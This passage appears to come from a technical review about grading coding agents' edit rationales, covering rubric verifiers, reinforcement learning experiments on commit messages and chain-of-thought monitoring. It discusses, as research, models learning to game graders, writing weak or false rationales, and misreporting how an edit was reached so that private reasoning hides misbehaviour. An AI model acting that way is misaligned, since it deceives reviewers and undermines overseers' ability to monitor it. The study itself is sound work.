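If the grader has the request, it may not need a rationale at all. It can work out what the request demands and check the edit against that. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, did this with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with a weight for each. An agent reads the issue, explores the project and writes the rubric. Another model then marks each criterion as met or not for a given patch. If wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, the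 score is:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A rubric for `page_count` might have four criteria: 20 items give 2 pages (weight 3), 21 items give 3 pages (weight 3), the function still rejects a page size of zero or less (weight 2), and the edit changes no other function (weight 1). If edits A and B both keep the size check, edit A scores 9/9, edit B 6/9 and edit C 7/9. Edit B loses points for the empty page and edit C for the dropped check, and neither deduction requires a rationale from the model that made the edit. But averaging the criteria can let a faulty edit pass. In part of their analysis, Raghavendra and colleagues count a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance, so edit C would be accepted with 0.78 despite dropping the check.

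The rubrics were tested on 500 real issues, with 16 attempted patches for each. Choosing the patch with the best rubric score solved 54.2% of the issues for one coding model, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for a model that judged each patch without a rubric. A perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. The rubric scores also separated patches that passed the hidden tests from those that failed, with an AUC of 0.886 for another coding model. Quatrain's AUC was also 0.886, but it was measured on different patches, so the match doesn't show which method is better.

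Some patches passed the hidden tests but scored badly on the rubric. In a sample of 100 issues, 54% of the rubric's criticisms of these patches were useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were not useful, for instance because the rubric required one particular fix. GPT-5 both graded the patches and judged which criticisms were useful, so a person might classify them differently.

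In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent again wrote the criteria from the problem statement and the code before the change. The only information it had about the correct patch was the line count, which set the rubric's approximate length. The grader therefore has a standard that the model being graded did not help write.

When a request is detailed, a rubric can cover the purpose without a rationale. A rationale is more valuable when the request is vague. If the owner wrote only "fix the page count", whoever writes the rubric has to guess the purpose, as the coding model did. Both might guess "show every item" when the owner wanted room for a new one. A rationale shows the owner the model's guess, so the owner can correct it. An automatic grader can't mark the guess right or wrong, because it has no record of what the owner wanted.

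Sometimes the grader has no request to consult. *Consider What Humans Consider* (Li, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared good human-written messages for 262 commits with messages from a system that could also read issue reports and pull requests. In 177 of the 262, the system missed some of the context that the human had used. The most common gap, in 99 cases, was a goal that the human had explained in the message without citing any issue or pull request, such as "change required after plexus update". For such edits, the human message may be the only record of the purpose. The problem should be rarer for a coding agent's edits, because an agent usually works from a request, but agents also make many small edits that nobody specifically requested.

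### The nearest training experiments

Nobody seems to have published a training run that rewards a model for the rationales it attaches to its own edits and then measures what happens to the edits. The closest is one part of a larger experiment. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ASTOR*, used reinforcement learning to train two models on four tasks, one of which was writing commit messages. They also trained a separate version of each model on every task alone. For the message task, the reward depended on how closely the text resembled the human-written message. The table shows what the training on messages alone did, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100:

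| | Overlap with human messages (BLEU) | Coding problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before | 23.8 | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after | 41.2 | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 33.8 | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 40.8 | 40.7% |

The messages became much more like human ones, while coding scores fell for one model and rose slightly for the other. Neither coding change means much, because all the coding scores in the paper are consistent with a test of 135 attempts, which would make the fall seven attempts and the rise three. The older model also got better at predicting a program's output, from 41.0% to 50.8%, but training on any of the other three tasks improved this by about as much or more, so the messages probably had little to do with it.

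Chen and colleagues also trained each model on all four tasks together. The older model then solved 41.5% of the coding problems and wrote messages with a BLEU score of 35.2, so rewarding messages doesn't have to harm the code. The researchers didn't train a version on only the other three tasks, so the results don't show whether the messages helped. In every version, the model described other people's diffs and never had to explain its own choices. The reward was based on the wording of the messages, which is a poor guide to whether they are true.

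Rewarding overlap is an older idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) covers a system that optimized summaries for ROUGE in the same way. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) describes a more useful reward. One version of its model for writing review comments received a higher reward when a second model could implement the comment more easily. The reward improved with training, but like the test that rebuilds an edit from its message, it would also favour text that repeats the new code.

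Other work uses similar methods to reward the edit instead of the text. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an agent writes a rubric for each issue, which training uses to give feedback on the steps of a task. The criteria cover where the coding agent looks, what kind of edit it makes, whether it avoids repeating failed checks, and how many steps it takes. None of these criteria requires an explanation. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses the problem, illustrated by edits A and B, that solutions of different quality can pass the same tests. A grader ranks the solutions that pass, and training shifts credit from the worse ones to the better ones without changing the total. If that grader detected the empty page at 20 items, edit A would get more credit than edit B, again without a rationale.

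### Would the model learn to please its grader?

A model rewarded for its text will tend to write whatever its grader scores highly, true or not. Training makes this more likely than a single test of the grader suggests. Suppose a grader lets through one false rationale in five, about the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 missed invented changes in Wan and colleagues' test. If a model writes eight false rationales for edit B, and the grader's mistakes are random, the chance that at least one gets through is:

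1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

When the grader wrongly accepts a rationale, training reinforces it. If the grader's mistakes are systematic, perhaps because it accepts any mention of customer complaints as true, the model can learn to mention complaints every time.

ASTOR's results on messages show a mild form of this. The older model had its highest BLEU score, 41.2, after training on messages alone, but that version scored only 17.3 on METEOR, compared with 20.2 for the version trained on all four tasks. METEOR was the overlap measure that agreed best with people's judgments in Zeng and colleagues' test.

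Running the program makes the trick harder, because wording can't change what `page_count` returns for 20 items. But the model writes both the promise and the code that is tested against it, so it can make the test easier to pass by writing a weaker promise. "Adjust how pages are counted" is true of edits A, B and C, so all three would pass any test derived from it. The request check has to reject a promise that weak, and it is safer if someone fixes the criteria before the model writes anything, as with the rubrics.

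Another defence is to reward the text for its effects. *CODESKILL* (2026) does this for "skills", pieces of written advice that one model prepares for a coding agent. A judge's opinion of a skill isn't enough, because plausible advice may go unused or do no good. The training therefore also runs the agent on a task with the skill and compares its performance without it. If R_Q is the judge's score, R_E the score for any improvement, R_A the evidence that the agent actually used the skill, and λ the weight on the judge's opinion, then the reward for a new skill is:

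R = λR_Q + R_A × R_E

Without R_A, a skill could be rewarded for a task that the agent would have solved anyway. Rationales could be rewarded for helping a reviewer make correct decisions on a mix of sound and faulty edits.

There is some evidence that optimizing text for an automatic grader can also please people. Li and colleagues built a system that repeatedly rewrites a commit message, guided by several automatic evaluators. In their human evaluation, the rewritten messages beat those from other systems and from the original developers between 40.3% and 78.4% of the time. This is much weaker optimization than training, because the system changes the message without changing the model and usually starts from a developer's message, which gives it a true purpose to build on. The ratings also measured quality, and a reader can rate a well-written reason highly even if it is false.

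Leaving rationales ungraded isn't safe either. Training a model only to imitate human messages doesn't specifically reward true ones, and the small models that Liu and colleagues tested misdescribed the edit in 14% to 22% of their messages. Models can learn to exploit a grader, but they also learn to exploit tests, and tests are still used to check code. Grading rationales is worthwhile if it removes more false ones than it teaches the model to disguise. That depends mostly on how much of the grading is based on running the program and on a request that the model can't rewrite.

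### Rationales and private reasoning

Many models write private reasoning before they answer. The case for grading that text is much weaker than the case for grading a rationale. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders don't see this reasoning during reinforcement learning.

A model's private notes are hidden from the grader because people use them to catch misbehaviour. Suppose the notes read "tried adding one, the test passes, stop here", while the model's rationale for edit B is "round up so that a partial last page is shown". Anyone who reads both can see that the rationale misreports how the model arrived at the edit. If a grader had been rewarding sensible-looking notes, the model might have learned to write about partial pages there too. Readers would then see no mismatch, even though the model still stopped at whatever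 passed the test.

The two are hard to keep apart in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the private reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI became less worried about these particular cases after its own analysis, which the reviewer mostly agrees with. But it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and it aims to avoid such pressure.

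A rationale is part of the finished work, and a reviewer will act on it, so the model's developers can reasonably hold it to a standard, as they do the code. Rewarding the rationale may still affect the model's private reasoning, because the same model writes both and could carry habits from one to the other. Developers could check for this by comparing rationales with private reasoning on a sample of edits. They would have to keep the results out of the reward, or the model would end up writing its private reasoning for a grader too.
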